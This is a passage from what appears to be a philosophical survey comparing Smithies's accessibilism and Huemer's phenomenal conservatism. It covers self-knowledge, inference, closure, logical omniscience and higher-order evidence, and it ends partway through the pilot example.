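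In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies argues that replacing knowledge with justified belief doesn't avoid the argument, even though a justified belief usually doesn't have to be safe from error. Ana's belief is justified only if she bases it on her evidence, which requires that she wouldn't be just as confident without that evidence. On the simple theory, her evidence that she feels cold is the feeling itself. At the last moment when she feels cold, her belief is badly based and therefore unjustified, because she would be almost as confident a millisecond later, without the feeling.

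### The speckled hen

Smithies's reply to Williamson uses Ernest Sosa's version of an old puzzle about a speckled hen. If you see a hen with 3 speckles, you can justifiably believe that you are experiencing 3 speckles. If the hen has 48 speckles and you see them all at a glance, you can't justifiably believe that you are experiencing 48. The puzzle is why the two cases differ if having an experience is conclusive evidence that you are having it.

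Smithies answers that the second experience doesn't represent the hen as having exactly 48 speckles, and may not represent it as having any exact number. So the hen doesn't look to you to have 48 speckles, and the simple theory doesn't imply that you have justification to believe that it has 48. Huemer can say much the same, because it doesn't seem to you that there are 48.

But Smithies thinks colour raises a version of the same problem that this answer doesn't solve. Suppose red-48 and red-49 are two very similar shades. You might be able to tell them apart side by side, but do no better than chance when you see them one after the other. Your experience may still represent the exact shade, red-48. On the simple theory, your evidence then makes it certain that you are experiencing red-48, even though you could only guess which of the two shades it was.

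Sosa explains why you can justifiably believe that you are experiencing red, but not that you are experiencing red-48, by arguing that only the first belief is safe from error. Smithies objects that the same contrast arises when safety can't explain it. If you hallucinate a bloody dagger, you can justifiably believe that there is something red in front of you, but not that there is something red-48. Both beliefs are false, so neither is safe from error. He thinks the beliefs differ in how you base them. You wouldn't believe that there was something red unless your experience represented something red, but you might easily believe that there was something red-48 when it represented red-47. On his view, you have propositional justification for both beliefs, but you can turn it into doxastic justification only for the first.

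Huemer needs a similar distinction for the belief about the dagger, because weak phenomenal conservatism also implies that an experience that presents something as red-48 gives you some justification to believe that it is red-48. He doesn't need one for the belief about your experience, because the global principle gives you no justification to believe that you are experiencing red-48, rather than red-49, if you have no introspective seeming that you are.

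### Evidence that Ana cannot use

Smithies replies to Williamson in chapter 11 of his 2019 book, which also discusses the hen. His earlier reply, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, distinguishes being in an *epistemic* position to know something, which depends on your evidence, from being in a *doxastic* position to know it, which also requires the ability to use that evidence. In his summary of the book, published alongside Byrne's commentary, he defines accessibilism using the first notion: for any proposition, you are in an epistemic position to know whether you have justification to believe it.

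Williamson's argument requires a series of moments so similar that Ana can't know she feels cold at one unless she also feels cold at the next. Neighbouring moments are similar in how Ana *treats* her evidence, since she is almost equally confident at each, so the argument may show that she sometimes lacks the ability to know that she feels cold. But neighbouring moments aren't all similar in what her evidence *is*. At the last moment when she feels cold, her evidence makes it certain that she does. A millisecond later the feeling is gone, and her evidence makes it certain that she doesn't. Step 2 is therefore false if "knows" means only that she is in an epistemic position to know, and step 1 is false if it means that she actually knows.

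This is a consistent reply, but it has a strange consequence. The evidential probability that Ana feels cold falls from 1 to 0 in a millisecond, and a fully rational person would go from certainty that she felt cold to certainty that she didn't. No human being could do this. (The discussion of higher-order evidence covers probability models on which access to your own evidence is imperfect.)

The distinction also makes it harder to keep external facts out of your evidence. An externalist could say that when the hologram fools Ben, his evidence includes the fact that he isn't really seeing a cup. On this view, Ben is in an epistemic position to know this fact but lacks the ability to use it as evidence. Smithies said the same about Ana and her feeling of cold, so he can't object merely that Ben is unable to tell he isn't seeing a cup.

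Smithies gives two answers. The first is that you see a cup only if the cup causes your experience in the right way, and a clever enough demon could interfere with the cause without leaving you any sign. He admits that a determined opponent could still insist that you are in an epistemic position to know about the cause, so he adds a second answer. If you had justification to believe that you weren't in a position to know something whenever you weren't, that justification would defeat your justification to believe the thing itself. You could then have justification to believe only what you were in a position to know, and since nobody can know a falsehood, no false belief would be justified.

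That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks that Vicki's beliefs are justified. But it means that Smithies distinguishes Ana's feeling from Ben's hologram by judging what a perfectly rational person could get wrong, rather than by any difference in what Ana and Ben can detect. He thinks that a hologram could fool such a person, but that she couldn't be wrong about the exact millisecond at which she stopped feeling cold.

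### Knowing what you believe

The simple theory also covers beliefs, so if you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, your evidence makes it certain that you believe this. Since fully rational people believe whatever their evidence makes certain, they know all of their own beliefs. In *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, Gertler (2022) calls this the "ubiquity of self-knowledge" thesis.

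Smithies argues that rational people know what they believe, because he thinks this best explains a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. It would be irrational to believe "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", even though this could easily be true. If rational people didn't know what they believed, they could believe that it was raining and also, on misleading evidence, reasonably believe that they had no such belief.

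Gertler (2021), in *Book Symposium*, replies that this combination does seem possible, because a demon might fabricate evidence that you don't believe something you do believe. Smithies says you would then be rational only by standards that allow for human limitations, whereas his thesis is about ideal rationality. Gertler doubts that the thesis then tells us much about ourselves. She thinks we often, and perhaps always, infer what we believe from evidence, and ideal rationality doesn't protect against misleading evidence. So if ideally rational beings are never wrong about their beliefs, they must know them in some way that we don't.

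It is also unclear how a person could use the justification that Smithies describes. One way might be to ask yourself whether it is raining, judge that it is, and conclude that you are disposed to judge that it is. Gertler thinks that the step from a single judgement to a lasting disposition is an inference, so this method would not provide the direct self-knowledge that the simple theory promises. She adds that this is not Smithies's own account.

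Gertler's other objection is to Smithies's account of belief as a disposition to make conscious judgements. Suppose that Elena sincerely judges that men and women are equally good leaders, but she hesitates to follow women's instructions and is surprised when their plans succeed. On a common view of belief, whether she believes that they are equally good depends partly on how she acts, reasons and feels, and she could be wrong about whether she believes it. On Smithies's view, only her disposition to judge matters. Gertler objects that he hasn't explained how we know our beliefs in the ordinary sense. Smithies could reply that his sense is the one that matters for justification, but Elena might still be unable to tell by introspection whether she has the belief in the ordinary sense.

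The Precarious Peak example raises a related difficulty even if we accept Smithies's account of belief. On his theory, your evidence makes it certain that you believe your friend is unreliable, even while you could search your mind and fail to find this belief. If he left such beliefs out of your evidence, he could use "access" in a more ordinary sense. But they would then no longer defeat your friend's prediction, and you would have justification to believe that you could complete the hike.

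## Logic and inference

According to Smithies, logical truths such as the one about the chipped cups are also certain on Ana's evidence, whether or not they seem true to her. On Huemer's view, she has justification to believe them only if they seem true to her, perhaps because they seem to follow from other things that do. The two theories therefore differ on what makes reasoning good, most of all in cases where people reason badly.

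### Inferential seemings

Suppose you come home to a shredded couch, know that the cat has been in all day, and conclude that the cat did it. Moretti (2017), in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, uses this example to explain Huemer's 2016 theory of inference. Huemer thinks that when you draw the conclusion you have an *inferential seeming*, an experience in which it seems to you that the cat shredded the couch, or probably did, in light of what you already believe. Chudnoff (2024), in *Inferential Seemings*, says that you have this experience when you follow an argument to its conclusion, but not when you merely accept each line without seeing how the conclusion follows.

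As Moretti sets out the theory, your belief in a conclusion is justified if it meets five conditions:

- You justifiedly believe the premise.
- It seems to you that, in the light of the premise, the conclusion is true or probably true.
- Your justification for the premise doesn't depend on your having justification for the conclusion.
- You have no defeater strong enough to remove all your justification for the conclusion.
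- Your belief in the premise causes your belief in the conclusion by way of the seeming, and in the normal manner.

The last condition rules out beliefs with strange causes. You might see that the evidence points to the cat but refuse to believe it because it upsets you. If a well-meaning brain scientist detects this and implants the belief, you haven't inferred it.

The seeming has to present the *conclusion* as true, not merely the claim that the premise supports it. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that the conclusion follows from them. The tortoise accepts that too, then asks for another premise connecting all of these to the conclusion, and so on. Huemer worries that a seeming which only linked premise to conclusion would lead to a similar regress. He also allows background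 beliefs to shape the seeming without coming to mind. For example, you can suspect the cat without thinking about claws, though you would agree that claws are relevant if somebody asked.

Requiring that you *justifiedly* believe the premise is stricter than the version Smithies discusses, which requires only that the premises seem true. Dora's wishful belief that the museum is free on Sundays makes it seem to her that she won't need any money there. If seeming true is enough, she has justification for the conclusion even though she has none for the premise. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer suggests two ways to avoid this. The first is to say that whenever a premise is unjustified, you have justification to believe that it is unjustified, which undercuts the conclusion. But this relies on a kind of accessibilism that the global principle doesn't support. The second, which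 Huemer finds perhaps more natural, is to restrict phenomenal conservatism to beliefs that aren't inferred and add a separate rule for inference that requires justified premises.

The narrower version gives the right result about Dora, but it means that one simple principle no longer covers everything. Huemer can still say, as he did in reply to Conee, that every chain of inference starts from appearances. (Moretti argues that noticing an inferential seeming weakens it, as he and McCain argue about perceptual experiences.)

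### Justified conclusions from bad proofs

None of the five conditions requires that the premise actually support the conclusion. Huemer defends this with the example of a skilled mathematician who has just completed an apparent proof of a theorem from a single premise. The reasoning wasn't especially difficult, the result isn't surprising, and he has carefully checked every step. But he has made a subtle mistake, and the premise doesn't support the theorem at all. Huemer judges that the mathematician is still justified in believing the theorem.

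Michael Tooley objects that a belief based on a fallacious inference is never justified. Huemer answers that a mathematician who hasn't noticed a mistake in his proof couldn't explain why he refused to accept its conclusion. He couldn't point to the mistake, because he has no reason to think he made one. As far as he can tell, the proof is good, so rejecting the theorem would be arbitrary.

Mathematicians do make such mistakes. *Mathematical Justification without Proof* (De Toffoli 2025) describes Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The argument was careful, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found a counterexample to one of its steps. No one found a genuine proof for roughly a century. De Toffoli agrees with Huemer that someone in Kempe's position can be justified.

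In Huemer's example, the mathematician is skilled and careful and his error is subtle, but Huemer's theory requires none of this. De Toffoli therefore imagines two other mathematicians who believe the four-colour claim because of a hasty argument full of glaring mistakes. Mr. Absent is sloppy. Ms. Acid is normally meticulous, but a jealous rival has drugged her without her knowledge. The argument looks like a proof to both of them. Huemer can say that Mr. Absent has a defeater, since he has evidence of his own carelessness. Ms. Acid has no such evidence, so on Huemer's account she is as justified as Kempe.

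De Toffoli thinks this makes justification too easy to get, and requires the argument to meet a mathematical community's standards, which must be reliable. Kempe's argument met such standards until Heawood found the mistake, but Ms. Acid's never did. This condition depends on more than how things seem to the mathematician, so it faces Huemer's Absurd Speech objection. If two arguments seemed equally good to Ms. Acid but only one met the standards, De Toffoli would have to say that Ms. Acid was justified in accepting only that one. The condition is also a poor measure of how well a person is thinking. De Toffoli accepts that if the drugged Ms. Acid happened to write down an argument that met the standards, and had no defeaters, her belief would be justified.

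Anyone who thinks Vicki is justified in her vat has some reason to say the same about Ms. Acid, since neither can tell that something has gone wrong. Smithies would resist the comparison because he thinks mistakes in reasoning can make you irrational in a way that deceptive experiences can't.

### When fallacies seem valid

In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Smithies supports this with a more extreme case. *Modus ponens* is the rule for inferring q from "if p, then q" and p. *Affirming the consequent* is the fallacy of inferring p from "if p, then q" and q, such as inferring that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". Suppose it seems clear to Felix that affirming the consequent is valid and modus ponens isn't, and nothing seems to him to count against this. The global principle implies that he has justification to believe both falsehoods.

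Smithies argues that Felix can't be fully rational whatever he does. If he reasons as he thinks he should, he will keep committing the fallacy and never use modus ponens. If he reasons correctly instead, he will go against his own beliefs about logic, refusing to draw conclusions that he thinks follow from what he believes and drawing others that he thinks don't.

Huemer could say that Felix is rational but incompetent. Felix goes by how things seem to him, as everyone must, but things are not as they seem to him. This would fit what Huemer says about Ms. Acid. But it separates rationality from the ability to reason well so completely that someone could be perfectly rational and get every inference wrong.

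Defeaters can correct people whose logical seemings are mostly correct, which probably includes everyone who has ever lived, but not a thinker with no sound inferences to rely on. Felix might soon acquire a defeater, for example by concluding from the wet street that it rained and then learning from the weather records that it didn't. This would show *us* that his rule is unreliable. To learn this himself, Felix has to reason that a valid rule wouldn't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, that his rule just did, and that it is therefore not valid. If this inference doesn't seem valid to him either, the failure needn't give him any reason for doubt. There may also be a general difficulty about defeat. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that strong conservatives can't solve it without appealing to justified beliefs that don't ultimately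 rest on appearances.

Another reply is that nobody could be like Felix, because you don't have the concept *if* unless you can use it correctly. This has some force against Felix as described. If he infers p from "if p, then q" and q, but never infers q from "if p, then q" and p, the natural conclusion is that by "if p, then q" he means what we mean by "if q, then p", which would make his reasoning valid.

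Smithies answers that the conditions for having a concept must be lenient enough to allow the mistakes that real people make, including people with delusions. A thinker could meet these conditions and still reason badly enough to be irrational. He also asks why a conservative should require correct use of logical concepts when Vicki can have the concept of a tree and be wrong about every tree she seems to see. A conservative could leave that question to a theory of concepts, since phenomenal conservatism isn't a theory of what people can think. The point about lenient conditions is harder to answer, because it shows that the reply can exclude only thinkers who are wrong about nearly everything. The global principle still treats the rest as fully rational.

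### Closure

Smithies states a natural principle of *closure*: if p entails q, and you have justification to believe p, then you have justification to believe q. The global principle implies that closure fails whenever q doesn't seem true to you. Huemer may accept this, since the axioms of geometry entail theorems that most people have never considered.

A more modest principle says that if you have justification to believe p, and also to believe *that p entails q*, then you have justification to believe q. Smithies points out that Huemer has to reject this too, because a conclusion can seem to follow from premises that seem true without itself seeming true. He cites an example that Vann McGee published in 1985. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third.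 Consider this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

The argument has the form of modus ponens, and anyone who had read the polls had good reason to accept both premises. But the conclusion seems false, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

Huemer's theory gives a sensible verdict here, since the conclusion doesn't seem true and it is doubtful that anyone should have believed it. Smithies objects that nothing in the theory limits how often this can happen. Suppose Greta never finds that a conclusion seems true because of its premises. It seems to her that there is a cup on the desk, and that if there is a cup on the desk then there is something on the desk, but it doesn't seem to her that there is something on the desk. On the global principle, she has no justification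 to believe that there is. Her case is more troubling than Felix's because she makes no mistakes about logic that we could attribute to a difference in meaning.

### One premise and several

On Smithies's theory, single-premise closure holds because a proposition is at least as probable as anything that entails it. He also relies on this principle to derive accessibilism. If p entails q and p is probable enough to believe, so is q. Greta therefore has justification to believe that there is something on the desk, whether or not that seems true to her.

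McGee's argument need not be an exception. Suppose the probabilities of victory are 0.94 for Reagan, 0.05 for Carter and 0.01 for Anderson, so that premise 2 has probability 0.95. In standard logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part false. The conclusion is then equivalent to "Reagan or Anderson will win", which also has probability 0.95. In ordinary speech, it seems to concern how likely Anderson is to win *given* that Reagan doesn't, which is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 0.17. A defender of closure can say that the argument is valid only on the standard reading, where the conclusion is as probable as premise 2. They would then have to admit that modus ponens can fail for some conditionals as people ordinarily use them.

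Closure does fail when you combine uncertain premises. Suppose you have justification to believe whatever is at least 0.92 probable. It is 0.95 probable that there is a cup on the desk and, independently, 0.95 probable that the museum is free on Sundays. The probability that both are true is

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025,

which is below the threshold. You have justification to believe each proposition but not their conjunction. With fifty independent propositions at 0.95, the probability that all are true is about 0.077, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.923. You then have justification to believe each of the fifty, and also that one of them is false, although these fifty-one beliefs can't all be true. Many philosophers accept this result. An author who has checked every claim in a long book can reasonably expect it to contain a mistake somewhere.

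This means that Smithies also allows someone to have justification for the premises of a valid argument but not for its conclusion. If p and "if p, then q" are each 0.95 probable, q may be only 0.90 probable. But the conclusion's improbability can't exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities, which is 0.10 here. Nothing similar limits how far Greta's conclusions can fall short of her premises.

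### Certain before anyone proves it

If every logical truth has probability 1 on any evidence, then someone who believes exactly what the evidence supports is *logically omniscient* and knows all of them. Smithies extends the principle to all truths that a priori grounds conclusively justify, which presumably include those of arithmetic. On this view, an unproved theorem is already certain on your evidence. The four-colour theorem was certain on Kempe's evidence before he wrote his proof, and Heawood's discovery of the flaw in that proof did not reduce the theorem's probability.

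De Toffoli counts Smithies among those who tie justification in mathematics to genuine proof. That can be right only about doxastic justification, since on Smithies's theory you have propositional justification for a theorem without any proof. Huemer's mathematician fares worse if his supposed theorem is false, because its probability was then 0 throughout, despite all his care. In 2002 Huemer explained the case differently, by saying that the mathematician can infer the theorem from the proposition that he has just proved it. Smithies can't use this explanation, because "I have just proved it" entails the theorem and so also has probability 0.

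Ordinary uncertainty about mathematics is also hard to describe on this theory. The thousandth decimal digit of π is 9. It seems reasonable for someone who hasn't looked this up or calculated it to be about 0.1 confident that the digit is 9, and to refuse an even bet on it. But on Smithies's theory, this claim has an evidential probability of 1 even for that person.

### An ideal for ordinary thinkers

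Smithies replies that rationality is an ideal of good reasoning, which people approach by degrees. When we call someone rational in everyday life, we mean that they come close enough, by a standard that varies with context and allows for human limits. Felix falls far short and the careful mathematician only slightly, so we call only Felix irrational. Humans don't have to be able to reach the ideal. Smithies thinks a god or an angel might, but he says it wouldn't matter much if nobody could, as long as it makes sense to speak of coming closer.

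This helps with some of the cases. Kempe's reasoning was closer to a proof than Ms. Acid's, so Smithies can rank them without appealing to the standards of a community, whereas Huemer has trouble ranking them. It also helps with the history of mathematics. Euclid relied on diagrams for steps that his axioms don't support, such as the claim that a line entering a triangle through one side must leave through another. De Toffoli warns that if only arguments without such gaps confer justification, hardly anyone before the late nineteenth century had justified mathematical beliefs. Smithies can say that Euclid came very close.

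But closeness to the ideal doesn't always match what is reasonable. Iris has never calculated the thousandth decimal place of π and is 0.1 confident in each digit. Hugo is certain that it is 9 because 9 is his lucky number. The ideal thinker is also certain that it is 9, so Hugo's confidence matches the ideal and Iris's is far from it, yet Iris is obviously more reasonable. Smithies can answer that Hugo's belief is badly based, and that he would be just as certain of 9 at places where the digit is 4. This explains what is wrong with Hugo's belief but not why Iris's confidence is reasonable, because her evidence makes 9 certain instead of making each digit 0.1 probable.

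Smithies accepts that some ways of coping with our limitations are more reasonable than others, and that we can sensibly ask what we "should" believe given those limitations. His theory doesn't yet include a way to identify the more reasonable ones, and evidential probability can't settle this, because it doesn't depend on what a person is able to work out. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, raises a related problem for evidentialists generally. Two people with the same evidence may be justified in making different inferences from it because their abilities differ. Smithies can say that they differ only in doxastic justification, but he then needs to rely mainly on an account of competence when judging actual people.

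He points out that Huemer needs an ideal too, because people can't always form beliefs that fit the finer details of their experience. That is fair, but Huemer's ideal requires only that you respond to how things already seem to you. Iris can meet it if the ten digits seem equally likely to her. So Huemer's theory gives more usable advice to a thinker who has reached the limit of what she can work out, while Smithies's better explains why Felix and Greta are reasoning badly.

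### Adding explanation to appearances

Phenomenal explanationism, which McCain and Moretti defend against scepticism about perception, is also meant to repair conservatism's account of inference. In *Explanationist aid for phenomenal conservatism*, McCain (2018) argues that conservatives need help explaining both defeaters and inferential justification, and that facts about explanation can provide it. For instance, if you learn that the lights are red, they explain why the wall looks red, and you no longer need to suppose that the wall is red.

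Zhang (2024), in *Explanationism and the awareness of logical truths*, sets out explanationism's conditions for justification. You have justification to believe something if it is the best explanation of some of your evidence, which consists of appearances, or an *explanatory consequence* of that explanation, and the rest of your evidence doesn't defeat this justification. McCain added the clause about consequences in response to counterexamples. If you see two squirrels and two birds, you can conclude that there are four animals, but their being four doesn't explain why you see two of each. A golfer who watches a good putt roll towards the hole can conclude that the ball will go in, but its going in can't explain the golfer's present experience, because it hasn't happened yet. It still counts as a consequence, because the best explanation of what the golfer sees would explain the ball's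 going in much better than its missing.

This deals with both Felix and Greta. The best explanation of Greta's experience entails that there is something on the desk, so she has justification to believe it. Felix believes that affirming the consequent is valid, which is a logical falsehood, and McCain and Moretti hold that a contradiction can't be the best explanation of anything. But the theory also has Smithies's problem. Every explanation entails every logical truth, so everyone has justification to believe all of them. And if the careful mathematician's theorem is a logical falsehood, he has no justification to believe it.

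Zhang objects that this gives people justification for theorems they couldn't understand. Earlier versions of McCain's theory avoided this result by requiring that the explanation be *available* to you, meaning that you are disposed to have a seeming that it explains your evidence. Zhang argues that phenomenal explanationism can't restore this requirement, because the new seeming would need an available explanation of its own, and so on. Zhang suggests dropping the clause about consequences and letting inferential seemings justify the belief about the four animals. That would avoid omniscience, but Greta would again lack justification, since she has no inferential seemings.

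In *No Need for Explanation* (2024), Huemer also objects to the theory's treatment of logical truths. Suppose a hundred expert logicians credibly tell you that a certain logical truth has been decisively refuted. The best explanation of their testimony still entails that truth, as every explanation does, so on this theory nothing can defeat your justification for it. Huemer adds that the theory is too flexible to test against our judgements about what is justified, because those judgements partly determine which explanations we consider good.

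In *Defending Phenomenal Explanationism*, McCain and Moretti reply to the charge of flexibility by saying that Huemer's own counterexample is such a test. They concede that nothing can defeat your propositional justification for a logical truth, and note that standard probabilistic models of rationality have the same consequence. But they think the logicians' testimony defeats your *doxastic* justification, because you can no longer properly base the belief on your evidence.

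They don't fully explain why not, given that the evidence supports the belief as strongly as before. Their answer to another critic suggests a reason. They hold that a reflective belief is doxastically justified only if it rests on an undefeated appearance that your total evidence supports it. The testimony of a hundred logicians could defeat that appearance. On this account, what you have justification to believe depends on explanation, but whether you believe it justifiedly depends on something very like Huemer's inferential seemings. Smithies could say something similar about the logicians, but he would have to explain how testimony can defeat the appearance of support when, on his theory, it is certain what your evidence supports.

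## Higher-order evidence

The logicians' testimony is about logic, but it also gives you a reason to think you have reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence broadly, as evidence that bears on your ability to reason, how well you have used it, or your evidential situation. Huemer and Smithies both think that a fully rational person's beliefs fit her views about which of them are justified. Huemer calls this *metacoherence*, and Smithies argues that phenomenal conservatism can't explain why rationality requires it.

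### Believing what you think you shouldn't

Suppose it seems to Ana that there is a cup on the desk. She has just come from a seminar on scepticism, and it also seems to her that experience never justifies beliefs about things like desks and cups. She might then believe:

There is a cup on the desk, and I have no justification to believe that there is.

This could be true, since there are cups that nobody has any reason to believe in. But it would be odd for Ana to believe it, just as it would be odd for her to believe Moore's "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Philosophers use the term *epistemic akrasia* for holding a belief that you think you shouldn't hold, by analogy with akrasia, which is doing something that you think you shouldn't do.

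The global principle gives Ana justification for the odd belief if it seems true to her strongly enough and on balance. *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* describes two ways this could happen. Her introspective seemings might be wrong, like Magic Feldman's, so that it seems to her that she has no experience of a cup. Or phenomenal conservatism might seem false to her even though it is true, as it does because of the seminar. Smithies's point that rationality doesn't limit which seemings can occur together applies here too.

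Smithies argues that nobody could have justification for the odd belief. To know that it was true, Ana would have to know that there was a cup. Knowledge requires justification, so the second half of the belief would then be false. Ana can work out that the belief is unknowable, and Smithies thinks that you can't have justification to believe something if you can know that it is unknowable. This last premise is open to question. Before a lottery draw, your ticket may have a 0.999 probability of losing, and you may know that you can't know it will lose, but many people would say that you have justification to believe that it will.

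Huemer already agrees that such beliefs are irrational, so he doesn't need the argument. In a 2011 paper he proposed the *metacoherence requirement*, according to which believing something outright commits you, on reflection, to the view that you know it. He explains this by appeal to defeaters. As Smithies reports the proposal, you lose your justification to believe p if you have justification to deny that you have it, or even to suspend judgement about whether you have it. So if the seminar gives Ana reason to doubt that her belief about the cup is justified, the belief is no longer justified.

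### The JJ principle

Smithies objects that this solution assumes what it should explain. He has in mind the *JJ principle*, that you have justification to believe p if and only if you have justification to believe that you have it. Let J be the proposition that you have justification to believe p. The steps are:

1. If you have justification to deny J, or to suspend judgement about J, then you don't have justification to believe p. (This is Huemer's proposal.)
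2. So if you do have justification to believe p, you don't have justification to deny J or to suspend judgement about it.
3. You always have justification for some attitude towards any given proposition, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement. (Smithies calls this the *existence thesis*.)
4. So if you have justification to believe p, you have justification to believe J.

The conclusion is one half of the JJ principle: if you have justification to believe p, you also have justification to believe J, the proposition that you have justification to believe p. But on the global principle, you have justification to believe J only if J seems true to you, and p can seem true when J doesn't. Seemings therefore can't explain why the JJ principle should hold.

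Unless it is restricted, Huemer's proposal also has a bad result in ordinary cases. At first, Ana was absorbed in looking at the cup, and it didn't seem to her that she had justification for anything. If you have justification to suspend judgement about J whenever J doesn't seem true, then Ana had no justification to believe that there was a cup. Huemer could limit the existence thesis to propositions you have considered. Smithies replies that Huemer would still need the JJ principle whenever you did consider J.

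Huemer could reject step 3 if he accepted Tucker's "dead ends", cases where every attitude is irrational. Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, defends the step with the example of a drug that leaves you unable to respond properly to your evidence, so that you will form any attitude badly. But it is much more natural to say that the drug stops you from using your evidence than that no attitude fits the evidence. If your evidence doesn't favour belief or disbelief, it favours suspension.

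Huemer might do better to weaken step 1, so that only justification to *deny* J removes your justification to believe p. The weaker step still excludes Ana's odd belief, and it fits his earlier suggestion that rational people at least shouldn't be in a position to disapprove of their own attitudes. It no longer leads to the JJ principle, because you could have justification to believe p and to suspend judgement about J.

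Huemer would still have to explain why a seeming that you lack justification removes justification. The seminar hasn't made it seem to Ana that there is no cup. If she should simply go by whichever seeming about the cup is stronger, the seminar is irrelevant. Huemer can add a principle that makes it relevant, consistent with weak phenomenal conservatism, which allows for defeaters of any kind. But the global principle was supposed to explain all justification without such additions.

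### How accessibilism excludes the odd belief

On phenomenal accessibilism, no evidence could support the odd belief. Suppose again that you have justification to believe whatever is at least 0.90 probable on your evidence. If the probability on Ana's evidence that there is a cup is 0.95, it is certain on her evidence that she has justification to believe there is one. The second half of the odd belief therefore has probability 0, and so does the whole belief. If the probability that there is a cup is only 0.60, it is certain that she lacks justification, but the whole belief has a probability of only 0.60, which is too low. The same reasoning yields both halves of the JJ principle.

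A review of Smithies's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he calls this the "upward push" solution. If your evidence supports p to some degree, it also makes it certain that it supports p to that degree. A weaker requirement is that your confidence in p equal the average of the probabilities your evidence might give p, weighted by how likely each is. In *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, Smithies objects that a principle of this kind is too weak. Suppose you think it equally likely that your evidence makes p 0.7 probable and that it makes p 0.9 probable. The principle would then let you be 0.8 confident in p while being certain that 0.8 was the wrong level of confidence.

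Smithies regards this as another form of akrasia, but it looks more like sensible hedging, since you don't know whether to raise or lower your confidence. So someone could agree that Ana's odd belief is irrational without agreeing that evidential probabilities are always certain.

### The unmarked clock

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gives a model in which accessibilism fails. You are looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point to any of many equally spaced positions, and you can't distinguish neighbouring ones. In the simplest version, your evidence rules out every position except the actual one and its two neighbours. Before you look, all positions are equally likely.

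Suppose the hand is at position 20. Your evidence leaves open 19, 20 and 21, each with probability 1/3. Let p be the proposition that the hand is at one of these three. Its probability depends on where the hand is:

| Actual position | Positions left open | Probability of p |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | 1/3 |
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 1 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 2/3 |
| 22 | 21, 22, 23 | 1/3 |

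Since the hand is at 20, p has probability 1 on your evidence. But p has probability 1 only if the hand is at 20, and on your evidence the probability of that is 1/3. So you should be certain of p, and also think it twice as likely as not that your evidence fails to make p certain. More generally, if your evidence leaves open every position within h steps of the actual one, the probability that p is certain is 1/(2h + 1). If the positions are finer, so that h is 50, this probability is only 1/101.

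The model also violates the weaker requirement about averages. On your evidence, the average of the probabilities p might have is (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 = 7/9, but its actual probability is 1. According to *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, David Christensen and Adam Elga each adapted the clock to criticise a requirement of this sort, known as rational reflection.

Williamson argues that the result doesn't depend on his view that evidence is knowledge, because it arises for any kind of evidence that leaves open a range centred on the actual position. He gives a similar argument that it can be rational to believe something even when it is almost certain on your evidence that believing it isn't rational.

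The problem arises because the ranges overlap. At 20 you can't rule out 21, but at 21 your evidence would be different, because it would leave open 22 and not 19. Accessibilism doesn't allow this. Suppose your evidence leaves open a set of positions E, so that E has probability 1. By accessibilism it is certain that E has probability 1, so E must have probability 1 at every position in it. At each of these positions, then, your evidence would leave open nothing outside E. It also couldn't leave open only part of E, say F. If it did, F would have probability 1 at that position but a lower probability where you actually are. By accessibilism you would have to be certain of the lower probability, yet you can't rule out the position where F has probability 1. So your evidence must be the same at every position in E. Evidence therefore divides the possible positions into cells that don't overlap,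 such as {19, 20, 21}, {22, 23, 24} and so on.

It would be very strange if your eyesight divided a blank dial in this way. But Smithies thinks that your evidence is how the hand *looks*, so the cells he needs are groups of possibilities in which it looks the same to you. Suppose instead that a hand at any position is equally likely to give you the impression that it is at that position, the one before or the one after. If you have the impression that it is at 20, then it is equally likely to be at 19, 20 or 21, and your evidence is the same in all three cases. You can be certain that you have this impression and certain how probable it makes each position, as accessibilism requires.

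This revised model treats looking at the clock as an ordinary measurement with random error. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* likewise objects that Williamson's argument needs non-standard assumptions about observational error. But the revised model assumes that you can't mistake the impression of 20 for the impression of 21. When Conee and Feldman objected to an earlier version of his argument, Williamson replied that indistinguishable positions might look different to you even though you couldn't tell the looks apart. The argument then applies to impressions as it did to positions. Smithies has to answer, as he did about Ana's feeling of cold, that your evidence distinguishes the two impressions even if you can't. The clock case therefore refutes accessibilism only if your evidence doesn't distinguish impressions that you can't tell apart.

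### The pilot

A standard test case for higher-order evidence comes from Elga's *Lucky to Be Rational*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Aisha is flying a small plane and works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her reasoning is correct. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time. Let's add, from Smithies's version, that the warning is misleading because an instrument has failed. Aisha isn't impaired, but she has no way of knowing this.

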